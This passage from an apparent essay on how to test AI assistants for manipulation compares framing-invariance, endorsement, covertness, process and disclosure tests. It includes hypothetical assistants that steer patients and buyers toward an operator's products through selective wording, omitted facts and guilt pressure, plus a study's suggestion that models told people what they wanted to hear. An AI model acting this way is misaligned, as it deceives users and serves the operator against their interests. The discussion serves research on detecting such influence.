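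It is harder to say that any single answer deceived her. If the death rate is not unusually high, the wording has moved her closer to the truth by luck. And lowering her probability from 0.5 to 0.33 is not the same as coming to believe something false. An evaluator could make a stronger case against the assistant's policy by showing that it makes patients too optimistic on average.

People can protect themselves if they know that the speaker's interests conflict with theirs. In *Friend or Foe?*, Leong and McKenzie (2018) had 73 pairs of students play a game in which one described a quantity and the other inferred the reference point from the description. In the first half, both scored when the guess was correct. Speakers chose frames according to the reference point, and listeners drew the right conclusions. In the second half, the speaker scored only when the listener was wrong. Speakers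 stopped choosing frames consistently, and listeners stopped drawing different conclusions from different frames.

But the students knew the scoring rules and received feedback on their guesses. A patient who consults an assistant about treatments may not know that its operator profits from her decision, and she may never find out whether the other treatments were better. If she thinks the assistant is acting in her interest, she has no reason to discount its wording.

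### Random wording and the habits of language models

If the patient knows that a coin toss decided the wording, she should ignore the wording, because "mortality" is then equally likely whether or not *C* holds. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the wording in framing experiments is also uninformative, because the experimenter assigns the frames at random. Participants usually still respond as they would to someone who chose the words. The evaluator in an invariance test also assigns messages to groups at random, so she may be measuring how people respond to information they wrongly infer from the wording.

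A language model's wording isn't random, though the model doesn't choose it quite as a doctor would. The Bayesian argument requires only that a speaker's wording vary with the background condition, not that the speaker have opinions. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), a study of GPT-3.5, suggests that a model could learn consistent patterns of wording from human text without having the feelings that produce them in people. If human writers mention deaths more often when a treatment is unusually dangerous, a model trained on their writing might do the same. The patient's inference would then be partly sound, even though the model is not recommending anything.

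A model could also weaken the pattern by repeating the user's own term, following an operator's instructions about tone, or sounding encouraging because it was trained to. Suppose it uses "mortality" 30% of the time when the death rate is unusually high and 25% of the time when it isn't. After hearing "mortality", the patient in the earlier example should raise her probability that the rate is unusually high from 0.5 to only about 0.55. If she treats the model like the human speakers in that example, she will raise it to 0.75.

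An evaluator could measure directly how a model chooses between frames. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses a format she could adapt, in which researchers tell a model that it has tasted someone's cake and rated it from one to five stars, then ask which of several phrases it would say to the baker. The evaluator could replace the cake with a treatment whose death rate is above or below the usual level, and offer the two frames as answers. She could then use the resulting frequencies in Bayes' theorem to calculate how much a user should infer from the model's choice of frame. The frequencies would apply only to that model and setting, and the model might choose differently when it writes freely.

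### The defender's reply

Defenders of the test can accept that frames leak information and still doubt that this justifies the whole effect. Sher and McKenzie claim only that leaked information justifies the direction in which attribute frames shift people's judgments. A patient with good reason to be slightly more cautious may become far too cautious. To find out how large a shift is justified, a researcher would need to know how often real speakers use each frame and what other treatments the patient could have.

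Framing may also affect people without their inferring anything from the wording. "Lean" may bring pleasant things to mind, which then improve a person's view of the beef. Another explanation, query theory, is that a frame changes the order in which people think of arguments, and that the arguments they look for first come to mind more easily. Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, found that people who read about gains listed arguments for the sure option earlier and more often than people who read about losses. These differences helped to account statistically for the difference in their choices. This result doesn't rule out information leakage, because people might think of those arguments first if they took the wording as a recommendation.

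McKenzie and colleagues also argue that when wording changes someone's choice, the change need not be a mistake, even if the person inferred nothing from the wording. If a patient has no settled preference between two treatments, neither choice is wrong. A defender of the test can accept this and still object to the assistant's conduct, because the patient's treatment would then depend on the interests of the assistant's operator.

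The two sides may not disagree much in practice about an AI that picks its words to get a particular decision. Its wording either moves the patient without giving her a reason or gives her a misleading one, and both are objectionable. They disagree about an honest assistant that mentions deaths when a treatment is unusually dangerous. This assistant would fail the invariance test because its wording gives the patient a useful hint. A defender of the test could ask the assistant to state the comparison outright, for example by saying that 20% of patients die and that this is more than for most treatments, so that the patient could check the claim.

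### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A researcher could give people either the survival or the mortality rate, and vary what they know about how the wording was chosen. Some would learn that a doctor chose it freely, and others would watch a coin toss decide it. The researcher would then ask whether they accept the treatment, what they think the usual death rate is, and whether they think the doctor favours the treatment. The coin toss removes the information from the wording, so the explanations predict different answers after it:

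| Explanation of the framing effect | Beliefs about the usual death rate and the doctor's opinion | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| People draw inferences only from wording that is informative | Same under both wordings | Same |
| People draw the inferences out of habit | Different | Different |
| Wording affects people without any inference | Same | Different |

More than one explanation could be partly right, in which case the coin toss would shrink the effect without removing it.

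Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, came close to this design in six preregistered experiments with 1,211 participants. When they made the speaker seem less free to choose the frame, the framing effect shrank only occasionally, mostly when the same person saw both frames. It shrank consistently when they made the relationship between speaker and listener competitive instead of collaborative.

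The competition result fits the idea that people respond to information, since a sensible listener discounts a hint from an opponent. The other result fits less well, because a speaker with no choice of words isn't giving a hint. People may draw the inference out of habit, or the wording may affect them in some other way. Competition might also make people more careful in general, so that they work out the other percentage themselves.

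The answer would affect how to protect users. If people respond only to wording they believe is informative, telling them that an assistant's choice of words carries no information would be enough. If they draw inferences out of habit, that warning may fail, but telling them the usual death rate should help, since knowing what is typical seems to have helped the basketball experts. If they make no inference, neither measure is likely to work.

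## The objection that rewording can improve a decision

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a patient hears a treatment's survival rate or its death rate, and she knows this, so she can't infer anything from the choice of words. Some critics of the invariance test think she could still be right to refuse the treatment after hearing "20% die" when she would have accepted it after hearing "80% survive". Hearing about deaths may make her think about who would look after her children. She had that reason for caution all along, but the other wording might not have brought it to mind.

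A rewording can also show someone a fact that she could have worked out but didn't. A mathematical proof adds nothing to what the axioms imply, yet a mathematician may change her mind when she reads it. If an AI can improve decisions in either of these ways, a test that counts every change in a decision against the AI will penalise good explanations.

### Preferring an outcome under one description only

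The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2022 that some framing effects are rational. He has in mind people who know that two descriptions refer to the same outcome and still value it differently under each. In the classic experiments, by contrast, people usually don't notice that the outcome is the same, and they tend to revise their choices when someone points it out.

One of his examples comes from Aeschylus. The Greek fleet is waiting for a wind to take it to Troy, and a prophet tells its commander, Agamemnon, that he must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people. He would also rather fail his ships and people than murder his daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

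Let *o* be the outcome in which he makes the sacrifice and *b* the one in which he refuses. Let *F*₁ describe the sacrifice as following Artemis's will, and *F*₂ describe it as murdering his daughter. His preferences are then

*F*₁(*o*) ≻ *b* ≻ *F*₂(*o*),

where ≻ means "is preferred to". Bermúdez calls preferences quasi-cyclical when they have this form and the person knows that *F*₁(*o*) and *F*₂(*o*) are one outcome. Someone with truly cyclical preferences prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so whatever she picks, there is something she likes better. Bermúdez thinks Agamemnon avoids this problem because people choose between outcomes as they describe them to themselves. On that view his ranking has three items in a line and never returns to its start.

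Standard decision theory takes a person's options and preferences as given. Bermúdez points out that real people have to work out their options and what matters about each one, and that they can see some reasons only under certain descriptions. Macbeth can see killing the king as bravely taking the throne or as betraying a guest. Someone facing a complicated choice should be sensitive to all the relevant reasons, and Bermúdez argues that this can leave a rational person with quasi-cyclical preferences.

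He also cites experiments on patience, which are closer to what an AI might do. In one version, people choose between $5 today and $10 in a month. In another, they choose between "$5 today and $0 in a month" and "$0 today and $10 in a month". Readers could easily infer the zeros, but people who see them are more willing to wait. An assistant that added the zeros to help users save would therefore fail the invariance test. It is less clear whether this would improve their decisions, since someone who needs $5 for the bus home should take it today.

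### Whether Agamemnon's preferences really conflict

Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, reply that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. The sacrifice has a good aspect and a terrible one, and Agamemnon has to trade them off, as people do whenever they buy something good but expensive. Some invented numbers show how this could work:

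| What Agamemnon considers | Value to him |
|---|---|
| Following Artemis's will | +6 |
| Failing his ships and people | −5 |
| Killing his daughter | −10 |
| The whole sacrifice (6 − 10) | −4 |

Individually, the aspects rank in the order Bermúdez describes, with +6 above −5 and −5 above −10. But the whole sacrifice is worth −4, slightly better than refusing at −5. Agamemnon has one preference between the two outcomes, however they are described.

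Lau reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*. Someone who says she prefers coffee to tea usually means that she does if everything else is equal. She isn't inconsistent if she takes tea when the coffee is watery and overpriced. In the same way, Agamemnon can prefer failing his people to murdering his daughter, other things being equal, and still decide that he should sacrifice her in this case, where other things aren't equal.

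Another reply is that Bermúdez mistakes reasons for preferences. While Agamemnon is agonising over what to do, he has considerations on each side but no settled ranking. If he acted on both preferences, a priest could exploit him. Agamemnon plans to refuse the sacrifice, so the priest offers to let him follow Artemis's will for a small fee, and he pays. The priest then calls the sacrifice murder, and Agamemnon pays again to get out of it. He is back where he started with less money. Nobody in the play behaves like this, which suggests that the two descriptions give him reasons to weigh before he decides.

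It also seems that anyone who sees two descriptions as descriptions of one outcome must already have a view of it that is independent of both. Agamemnon can think, "I would kill Iphigenia, and this would be what Artemis wants," and ask whether he prefers that to refusing. Bermúdez would answer that this is just a third description, and that in hard cases a larger description does not settle the matter. He may be right that Agamemnon would still be torn, but then the reason is that a daughter and an army are hard to compare. Agamemnon can lack a settled preference between killing her and refusing without ranking the same outcome differently under different descriptions.

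I find the critics more convincing about preferences, but their account does not answer this objection to the invariance test. On their account, a person can overlook an aspect of an outcome, and a wording that brings it to mind will then improve her decision. If Agamemnon had thought only about the goddess, he would have valued the sacrifice at +6 instead of −4. Lau similarly says of self-control that someone who resists temptation only after reframing a future reward as a victory over temptation had previously underestimated what the reward was worth.

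But wording can also change how much weight someone gives an aspect of an outcome. Weisel and Zultan accept that a frame can affect behaviour by altering how someone perceives such an aspect. Suppose the word "murder" moves Agamemnon's value for killing his daughter from −10 to −12. The whole sacrifice is now worth −6, and he refuses. An observer who sees only that the word changed his decision can't tell whether it made him exaggerate the horror or recognise its true extent for the first time.

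### How far the argument reaches

Most of Bermúdez's descriptions are not logically equivalent. Someone could know that Agamemnon is about to kill his daughter without knowing that Artemis wants it, so the two descriptions give different information. They describe the same act only because of other facts that Agamemnon knows. An evaluator who limits the test to equivalent messages will not encounter this case.

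The argument applies in a simpler form to the survival and death rates, which are logically equivalent. Each rate may bring to mind a consideration that the other makes less prominent. Hearing the death rate improves the patient's deliberation if she would otherwise have ignored the possibility of dying, and hearing the survival rate might improve it if she was already thinking of little besides dying.

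Sometimes a frame changes the outcome. Lau gives the example of a project that will succeed only if the person approaches it with the right mindset, such as the belief that people can become more intelligent. He argues that the person is then choosing both the project and the mindset, so the principle of invariance still holds. An assistant could use this argument to defend describing a long course of rehabilitation in encouraging words, if patients who think about recovery do their exercises more reliably. Different wordings would then lead to different results, and a patient could have good reason to prefer one. But the operator would need evidence that the wording had this effect, because a seller could claim it for any cheerful description.

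Bermúdez's argument also defends only the person who responds to a frame. Someone who supports the test can accept this argument and still object to a speaker who mentions Artemis if he wants the fleet to sail and Iphigenia if he doesn't.

### Formats that make a calculation easier

The argument from limited reasoning is easier to assess because the decision often has a right answer. Suppose a family drives each of its two vehicles 12,000 miles a year, can afford to replace one, and wants to save as much fuel as possible.

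| Replacement | Miles per gallon | Gallons per 100 miles | Gallons per year | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old van with a newer van | 12 → 15 | 8.3 → 6.7 | 1,000 → 800 | 200 gallons |
| Small car with a hybrid | 30 → 50 | 3.3 → 2.0 | 400 → 240 | 160 gallons |

The newer van saves more fuel than the hybrid, but the hybrid looks much better in miles per gallon, because it adds 20 and the newer van adds only 3. Fuel used is distance divided by miles per gallon, so an extra mile per gallon saves more in a less efficient vehicle. Gallons per 100 miles are proportional to the fuel used, so with those figures the family only has to compare the two reductions, 1.7 for the newer van and 1.3 for the hybrid.

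In 2008, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found that people tend to judge fuel savings by the difference in miles per gallon, and recommended quoting fuel used per distance instead. The two measures are equivalent, since anyone can convert one into the other, but a family that changes its mind after seeing fuel used per distance has still learned something.

Medical tests raise a similar problem. Suppose that 2% of people have a disease, that a test detects it in 90% of those who have it, and that the test is wrongly positive for 5% of those who don't. A patient tests positive and wants to know how likely she is to have the disease. By Bayes' theorem, the answer is

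(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 27%.

Many people guess close to 90%, because they confuse the share of ill people who test positive with the share of positive people who are ill. The same facts are easier to use as natural frequencies, which are counts of people in an imagined population. Out of 1,000 people, 20 have the disease and 18 of them test positive. Of the 980 who don't have it, 49 test positive. So 67 people test positive and 18 of them are ill, which again gives 27%.

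In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported that people solve such problems much more often when they receive natural frequencies. One reason is that someone has already done part of the calculation. The counts of 18 and 49 are the two products in Bayes' theorem, multiplied by 1,000, so the patient only has to add and divide. (The formats are equivalent if she reads the counts as what one would expect on average, since a real group of 1,000 people would rarely match them exactly.)

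A patient who would agree to an operation after reading the percentages may ask for a second test after reading the counts. The invariance test measures only the size of this shift, Δ, so it would give the same result if a clinic replaced the counts with percentages to sell operations.

The paired gambles that Tversky and Kahneman used to defend invariance have this structure too. Adding the gambles together reworded the choice without changing it, and this stopped people from choosing the combination that was $10 worse. So their own evidence also shows that people need some presentations more than others to choose well.

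### Beliefs that depend on what a person is thinking about

Logicians have tried to model how someone can fail to see what her information implies. In the standard logics of belief, the content of a statement is the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be) in which it is true. "80% survive" and "20% die" are true in the same worlds, so these logics cannot represent a person who believes one but not the other. In these logics, a person also believes everything that follows from her beliefs, so no proof could teach her anything.

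*Constructive Decision Theory* avoids this by treating options as pieces of text, so it doesn't assume that a patient connects the two rates. But if beliefs depend only on the text, someone can believe that John is tall and handsome without believing that he is handsome and tall.

Berto and Özgün (2023), in *The Logic of Framing Effects*, allow fewer differences. They ask why physicians tend to favour surgery when told it has a 90% one-month survival rate but not when told it has a 10% death rate in the first month. They suggest that the physicians understand mortality but aren't thinking about it when they hear about survival. The arithmetic is trivial, both descriptions are easy to read, and the physicians have the concepts they need, unlike King William III, who had no beliefs about nuclear war because he lacked the concept.

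Their model therefore gives each statement a topic as well as a set of worlds. It also distinguishes working memory, which holds the few things a person is thinking about, from long-term memory, where she stores the rest. Let *O* be the set of worlds compatible with the information in her working memory, and *a* the topic she has in mind. She actively believes a statement *s* when two conditions hold:

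1. *s* is true in every world in *O*.
2. The topic of *s* is part of *a*.

Passive belief has the same two conditions, applied to all the information and topics in long-term memory. A patient who has just heard that 80% survive meets the first condition for actively believing that 20% die, since 20% die in every world where 80% survive. If mortality isn't on her mind, she fails the second condition, and though she may passively believe that 20% die, she doesn't use that belief when she decides.

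In this model, a speaker can activate the belief without giving the patient any information. Under one of Berto and Özgün's axioms, a person who actively believes *s* also actively believes *s*′ if *s* necessarily implies *s*′ and she has the topic of *s*′ in mind. So the remark "either 20% die or they don't" would be enough to make the patient actively believe that 20% die. The remark is true whatever the death rate is, but it brings the topic to mind, and what she already actively believes implies that 20% die.

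On this model, each medical wording is incomplete by itself because a patient who hears only the death rate may not think about survival, and vice versa. Giving her both rates puts both topics in her working memory, and Bermúdez notes that showing people both frames at once tends to reduce the classic framing effects.

Berto and Özgün's model doesn't explain why gallons per 100 miles are helpful. The family comparing vehicles is already thinking about fuel and makes its mistake in the division. The model is meant for typical framing effects, which Berto and Özgün do not think come from limits on computation, and its logic gives people unlimited ability to reason about whatever they have in mind. Under this logic, someone thinking about the right equations would automatically believe Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians centuries to prove. The model also ignores the order of facts,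 since "and" adds no topic of its own. Yet a shopper who stops at the first satisfactory search result might buy something else if the results were in a different order. Berto and Özgün accept that syntax-based approaches may suit such cases better.

*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) extends the idea of topics to what people intend. It holds that people need not intend everything they know to be equivalent to what they intend. For example, a patient who intends to have a treatment that 80% survive need not intend to run a 20% risk of death, although she knows she will run it. This gives Bermúdez limited support, because the patient's attitude could reasonably depend on the description even though she knows the two descriptions are equivalent. But the treatment is the same under both, and a logic that separates what she intends from what she merely foresees doesn't show that she should accept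 it under one wording and refuse it under the other.

### A test that allows improvements

A defender of the test could respond by making it work in one direction only. For each message *m*, the evaluator would measure *U*(*m*), the share of people who correctly answer questions about the relevant facts after reading it. If *U*(*m*) is clearly higher than *U*(*m*′), a speaker may replace *m*′ with *m* even though this changes decisions, but replacing *m* with *m*′ would still count against the speaker.

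Suppose that 30% of families pick the vehicle that saves more fuel after reading miles per gallon, and 70% do so after reading gallons per 100 miles. The original test measures a decision shift of 40 percentage points but doesn't identify which wording is at fault. If the families' answers about which vehicle saves more fuel follow the same pattern, the revised test allows the change to gallons per 100 miles and flags the reverse. The evaluator needs to know which vehicle saves more fuel, but not which one a family should buy, which may depend on its price or number of seats.

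The evaluator still has to decide which facts are relevant. A driver about to cross a desert with 12 gallons in the tank wants to know how far she can go. At 30 miles per gallon, the answer is 360 miles. This is harder to work out from 3.3 gallons per 100 miles, so miles per gallon is the better format for her. An evaluator who tested understanding with questions about range would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the two formats from one who asked about yearly savings.

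The revised test also says little about survival and death rates. Most people can subtract 80 from 100, so questions about the rates would probably give both wordings similar scores, and the shift would count against either. A critic who thinks that the death rate helps patients to deliberate would want the evaluator to check whether they had considered dying. But a patient can think about death too much as well as too little. Someone would have to say what the right amount is, and this is the kind of judgment that the invariance test was meant to avoid. (One rival test leaves it to the patient, by asking whether she would endorse her decision on reflection.)

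An assistant could also follow the revised rule in every conversation and still serve its operator. It might switch to the clearer format only when this favours the operator's vehicle. Otherwise, it would repeat the miles per gallon that the buyer mentioned. Using the earlier percentages, suppose that the operator's vehicle saves more fuel for half the buyers, and a rival's saves more for the other half. The assistant uses the clearer format with the first half, and 70% of them buy the operator's vehicle. It uses miles per gallon with the second half, so only 30% recognise that the rival's vehicle is better, and the other 70% buy the operator's.

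The operator therefore sells to 70% of buyers overall. It would sell to 50% if the assistant always used the clearer format or if it never did. The assistant has never replaced a clear format with an unclear one, so an evaluator who checked its rewordings one at a time would find only improvements. She would have to look at the cases in which it could have used the clearer format and didn't.

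## Other tests for manipulation, and the cases on which they disagree

Most proposed tests for manipulation by AI have nothing to do with equivalent wordings. They look at whether a person would stand by her decision, what the system is trying to achieve, how the influence works on her, or how much harm it does. Four cases bring out where they differ from the invariance test and from one another:

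- An assistant quotes survival rates for the treatments that earn its operator a commission, because more patients accept a treatment after hearing its survival rate.
- A family is about to buy a hybrid. The assistant converts miles per gallon into gallons per 100 miles, the family sees that a newer van would save it more fuel, and it buys the van.
- A carmaker's assistant tells buyers that its car won a safety award. It doesn't mention that a competitor's car won one from a more credible organisation.
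- A patient is inclined to refuse an operation. The assistant keeps reminding her that her children will blame themselves if she dies without trying it. This is true, and it affects her however the assistant phrases it.

The invariance test flags the commission case, as it should if the wording changes patients' decisions. It also flags the fuel case, but this is a false alarm because the two measures are equivalent and the family has just understood them better.

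Framing invariance misses the other two cases. Suppose that 70% of buyers choose the carmaker's car after hearing about its award, that every equivalent wording has the same effect, and that only 45% choose it after hearing about both awards. The decision shift across equivalent wordings is zero, although leaving out the competitor's award raised the share of buyers who chose the car by 25 percentage points. The evaluator can't add the fuller message to the set, because it isn't equivalent to the others. The reminder about the children also passes, because rewording it doesn't change the decision.

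### Whether the person would endorse her decision

The safety awards example comes from Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024). He notes that people tolerate this from advertisers because they expect it and can adjust for it. He doubts they will cope as well with AI systems that produce a much larger volume of persuasive text, perhaps of better quality, so he wants a stricter standard for AI than for people.

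His standard compares a person's decision with the one she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has seen all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think, given how hard the question is. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her away from the decision she would endorse under those conditions. It is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move her beliefs away from those she would then endorse.

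The conditions are only semi-ideal because Tarsney doesn't assume that the person in them understands the information or reasons well about it. He wants researchers to be able to put real people in these conditions, or close to them, and see what they decide. If the standard were the choice of a perfectly rational person, somebody would have to say what that choice is, and would impose their own opinions about rationality or the good on everyone else.

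The informed patient "endorses" a choice if she thinks her actual, uninformed self should make it, even if she would choose differently for herself. For example, a patient who knows little may be wise to get a second opinion, even though her informed counterpart doesn't need one.

For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the probability she starts with, *p*′ the probability she has after hearing the statement, and *q* the probability she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. In a simple version of the definition, the statement misleads her if

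| *p*′ − *q* | > | *p* − *q* |.

Suppose a patient initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to a treatment's death rate being unusually high, and would settle on 0.7 after reading everything. If hearing the survival rate lowers her probability to 0.33, the statement has misled her, because she is now 0.37 away from 0.7 instead of 0.2. A warning that raised her probability to 0.95 would also mislead her, because it would overshoot 0.7 by 0.25.

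Tarsney leaves the AI's intentions out of the definition, partly because it is unclear whether current systems have any and how anyone could identify them. He also thinks intentions are not the main concern. A system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous whatever its intentions, and a political campaign could send misleading AI-written messages without any of its staff knowing.

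This test does better than the invariance test on the fuel case, because a family that wanted to save fuel would endorse buying the van. It can also identify the one-sided awards as manipulation, if buyers who knew about both cars' awards would prefer the competitor's car. For the reminder about the children, the result depends on whether the patient would endorse having the operation. If she would, the assistant has moved her in the right direction, and the pressure it used doesn't count against it.

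Tarsney's definition of manipulation has a gap. For choices, Tarsney suggests comparing the option a person picks with the one she would have picked without the AI's intervention. Suppose a patient would otherwise have had no treatment. Fully informed, she would rank a rival's treatment first, the operator's second and no treatment last. Wording that steers her to the operator's treatment is not manipulative on this comparison, because she would rank that treatment above no treatment. To classify the wording as manipulative, an evaluator would have to compare her choice with the one she would have made after some other message, and would need to specify that message.

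Tarsney also wants to rule out well-meant deception, such as hiding evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people correctly conclude that vaccines are generally safe. His definition only partly does this. If a patient would endorse vaccination after reading everything, hiding the side effects does not count as manipulating that choice. It counts as deceptive only about a narrower question, such as whether the vaccine has those side effects.

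### The cost of finding out what people would endorse

To apply the definition directly, researchers would compare people's decisions before and after the AI's messages with those they endorse under semi-ideal conditions, across many people and a wide range of choices. Tarsney admits that this is "not remotely realistic to do at scale", because testing a single model would take thousands of hours of human work and developers can cheaply produce many variants of each model. He proposes training other AI systems to detect misleading statements and add context, partly by rewarding responses that move people towards the conclusions they reach after a long inquiry. Researchers would then need to measure the results of such inquiries only about once per generation of AI systems.

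*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses data from past deliberative polls as a cheaper approximation. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four such polls, held in the United States between 2019 and 2023, and assigned 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals and the rest discussed travel.

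Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction after the policy conversations as it had in the polls. The association was statistically significant for questions about both US politics and AI chatbots. It was absent among people who had talked about travel, so merely chatting with an AI doesn't explain it.

This evidence is about averages, whereas Tarsney's definition concerns individuals. Suppose that half the participants rate their support for a proposal at 9 out of 10, and the other half, who oppose it, rate theirs at 1. In the poll, deliberation brings supporters down to 8 and opponents up to 4, so the average rises from 5 to 6. In conversations with an AI, supporters go up to 10 and opponents up to 2. The average again rises from 5 to 6, but the AI has moved every supporter away from the view she would have reached through deliberation.

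Something like this may have happened. The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, while the conversations left it roughly unchanged. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

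A deliberative poll is also only roughly semi-ideal. Experts choose the briefing materials, participants deliberate in a group, and the results go out of date, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out issues such as immigration. They warn that an AI could depart from the polls because it gave people better information, so they recommend investigating large differences instead of training models to match the polls.

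### Incentive, intent and covertness

Another approach starts with the AI system and what it is trying to do. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes four features that definitions of manipulation draw on:

- Incentive: influencing the person would increase the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as if it were planning how its actions will affect some objective. This makes no claim about whether it has a mind.
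- Covertness: the person is unaware of the specific ways in which the system is trying to change her.
- Harm: she would have been better off without the influence.

An early version of the paper combines the first three, calling a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. The definition leaves out harm because people disagree about which changes are harmful, and because some influence, such as certain political advertising, seems to threaten people's autonomy without doing measurable harm.

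The words "as if" let evaluators judge a system whose training they know little about, but they also create a problem, because any behaviour maximises some objective. For a behaviour *x*, one can define an objective *f* with *f*(*x*) = 1 and *f*(*y*) = 0 for every other behaviour *y*, and a system that does *x* then acts as if it were pursuing *f*. One solution is to count only objectives that describe the system's behaviour compactly. Suppose an assistant quotes survival rates for its operator's 50 treatments and death rates for a rival's 50. An evaluator could list all 100 answers, or could say that the assistant is trying to increase its operator's sales. The second description is much shorter, so it is a reasonable account of the assistant's behaviour.

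The commission case therefore counts as manipulation if the patient doesn't realise that the assistant chooses its wording to make her accept. A notice saying that the operator earns a commission might not change this, because she could know about the commission without realising that it affects the wording. The missing award would usually count too, like the paper's example in which someone who doesn't want a traveller to board a plane tells her about real plane crashes.

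The fuel case could be another false alarm. An assistant rewarded in training for helping people save fuel has an incentive to change the family's decision, and the family may not notice that the new units changed it. The paper describes a similar difficulty with software that chooses the order of maths exercises, since such a program is supposed to change what students believe. The assistant could avoid the charge of manipulation by explaining why it changed the units.

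The reminder about the children doesn't count as manipulation under this framework because it isn't covert, since the patient can see what the assistant is doing. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) adopts the framework but gives guilt trips as a classic example of manipulation that the victim can recognise. Tarsney makes the same point about advertisements. The early version of the paper would classify a patient who objects to the pressure but gives in anyway as coerced, so it doesn't condone the assistant's conduct. However, she still has both options, and nobody has threatened her.

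Covertness is also hard to measure. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed the influence, but people may misunderstand how the system works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

### Influence that gets round a person's reasoning

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a fault in the process of influence. It builds on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, which also focuses on process. Rational persuasion gives someone relevant facts and sound reasons and lets her consider them, whereas manipulation bypasses or weakens her reasoning. On this view, manipulation wrongs her even if the attempt fails or she makes a good decision.

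In *Manipulation*, the philosopher Robert Noggle argues that all ordinary manipulation, from flattery to emotional blackmail, works by introducing a mistake. The mistake need not be a false belief. For example, a patient who knows all the facts about an operation could still give her children's guilt more weight than it deserves.

Of the six tests, this one best explains what is wrong with the reminder about the children, but someone has to decide how much weight their guilt deserves. If the patient thinks on reflection that sparing her children matters most, the reminder introduced no mistake. Also, not every appeal to emotion is suspect. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of graphic smoking warnings, which may tell smokers nothing new but do not clearly manipulate them.

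Noggle's account also reintroduces intention. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes it as centred on the influencer, an agent who intentionally affects someone's attitudes. To apply it to an AI, an evaluator would need to drop or replace the intention condition.

Another version of the process test avoids judging how much weight a consideration deserves. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), the philosopher Thomas Douglas argues that people have a right against interference that significantly alters their mental states through processes insensitive to the relevant reasons. An evaluator could check for this with the reverse of the invariance test, by keeping the message the same and changing the facts. Suppose that without the reminder about their children, 70% of patients accept an operation that 80%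 survive, but only 30% accept one that 40% survive. With the reminder, 85% accept either operation. The survival rate no longer makes any difference, which suggests that the pressure has displaced patients' other reasons. (It could also mean that the children's feelings are a good enough reason by themselves, so the result isn't conclusive.)

The fuel case easily passes process tests, since the new units help the family reason. The commission case fails them whichever explanation of framing effects is right, because the wording gives the patient either no reason or a misleading one.

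The safety award is harder to classify, because it is a relevant fact and buyers can think about it as carefully as they like. The definition in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* includes misrepresenting information to bypass informed reasoning, which might cover leaving out the competitor's award. But the baseline in the experiments was the decisions of a control group who read cards that favoured one option. Both groups therefore received one-sided facts, and the experiments measured only what the conversation with the AI added.

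Tarsney objects to process tests because good influence can also bypass deliberation. For example, a driver who trusts her navigation app turns left without thinking when it tells her to, and Tarsney sees nothing wrong with this if the app is reliable. Defenders could reply that she has good reason to trust the app and that it isn't designed to stop her from thinking. That reply would fail if the app sent her past a particular restaurant for a fee, although the instruction would look the same to her.

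The Google DeepMind study counted how often its model used manipulative tactics and separately measured how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. More frequent use of these tactics did not consistently predict larger changes. An AI may therefore try to manipulate people often with little success, or change many decisions with few recognisable tactics.

### Whether the influencer would be willing to explain

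Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its AI models to behave, includes a test Claude can apply to itself. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The constitution presents this as a warning sign, not a definition of manipulation.

The test resembles the one for covertness, but the two give different results in the fuel case. The family may not realise that the change of units affected its decision, so the influence may be covert. But the assistant could comfortably say, "I changed the units because miles per gallon makes the hybrid look better than it is," whereas it could hardly tell a patient that it quoted the survival rate because people who hear it buy more.

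The answer about the safety award depends on what buyers expect. An assistant that introduces itself as the carmaker's salesman could admit that it mentions only its own company's awards, since few people expect otherwise, but one that buyers take for an independent adviser could not. This seems sensible, because buyers who know they are talking to a salesman can discount what they hear.

The reminder about the children probably fails, since the assistant would have to say that it kept raising the subject because guilt makes patients agree. But a sincere speaker might be comfortable saying this. A relative who believes the operation will save the patient's life may tell her openly that he is trying to make her feel guilty.

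The test's main weakness is that it relies on the influencer's own standards. A system trained to regard sales pressure as good service would have no discomfort to notice. Outsiders could use a tougher version by telling some users how the assistant chooses its messages and checking whether the messages still work. If patients stop responding to the survival rate once they know why the assistant quotes it, the influence depended on their not knowing. This version wouldn't help with appeals to guilt, which may work just as well on someone who has been warned.

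### The prohibition in European law

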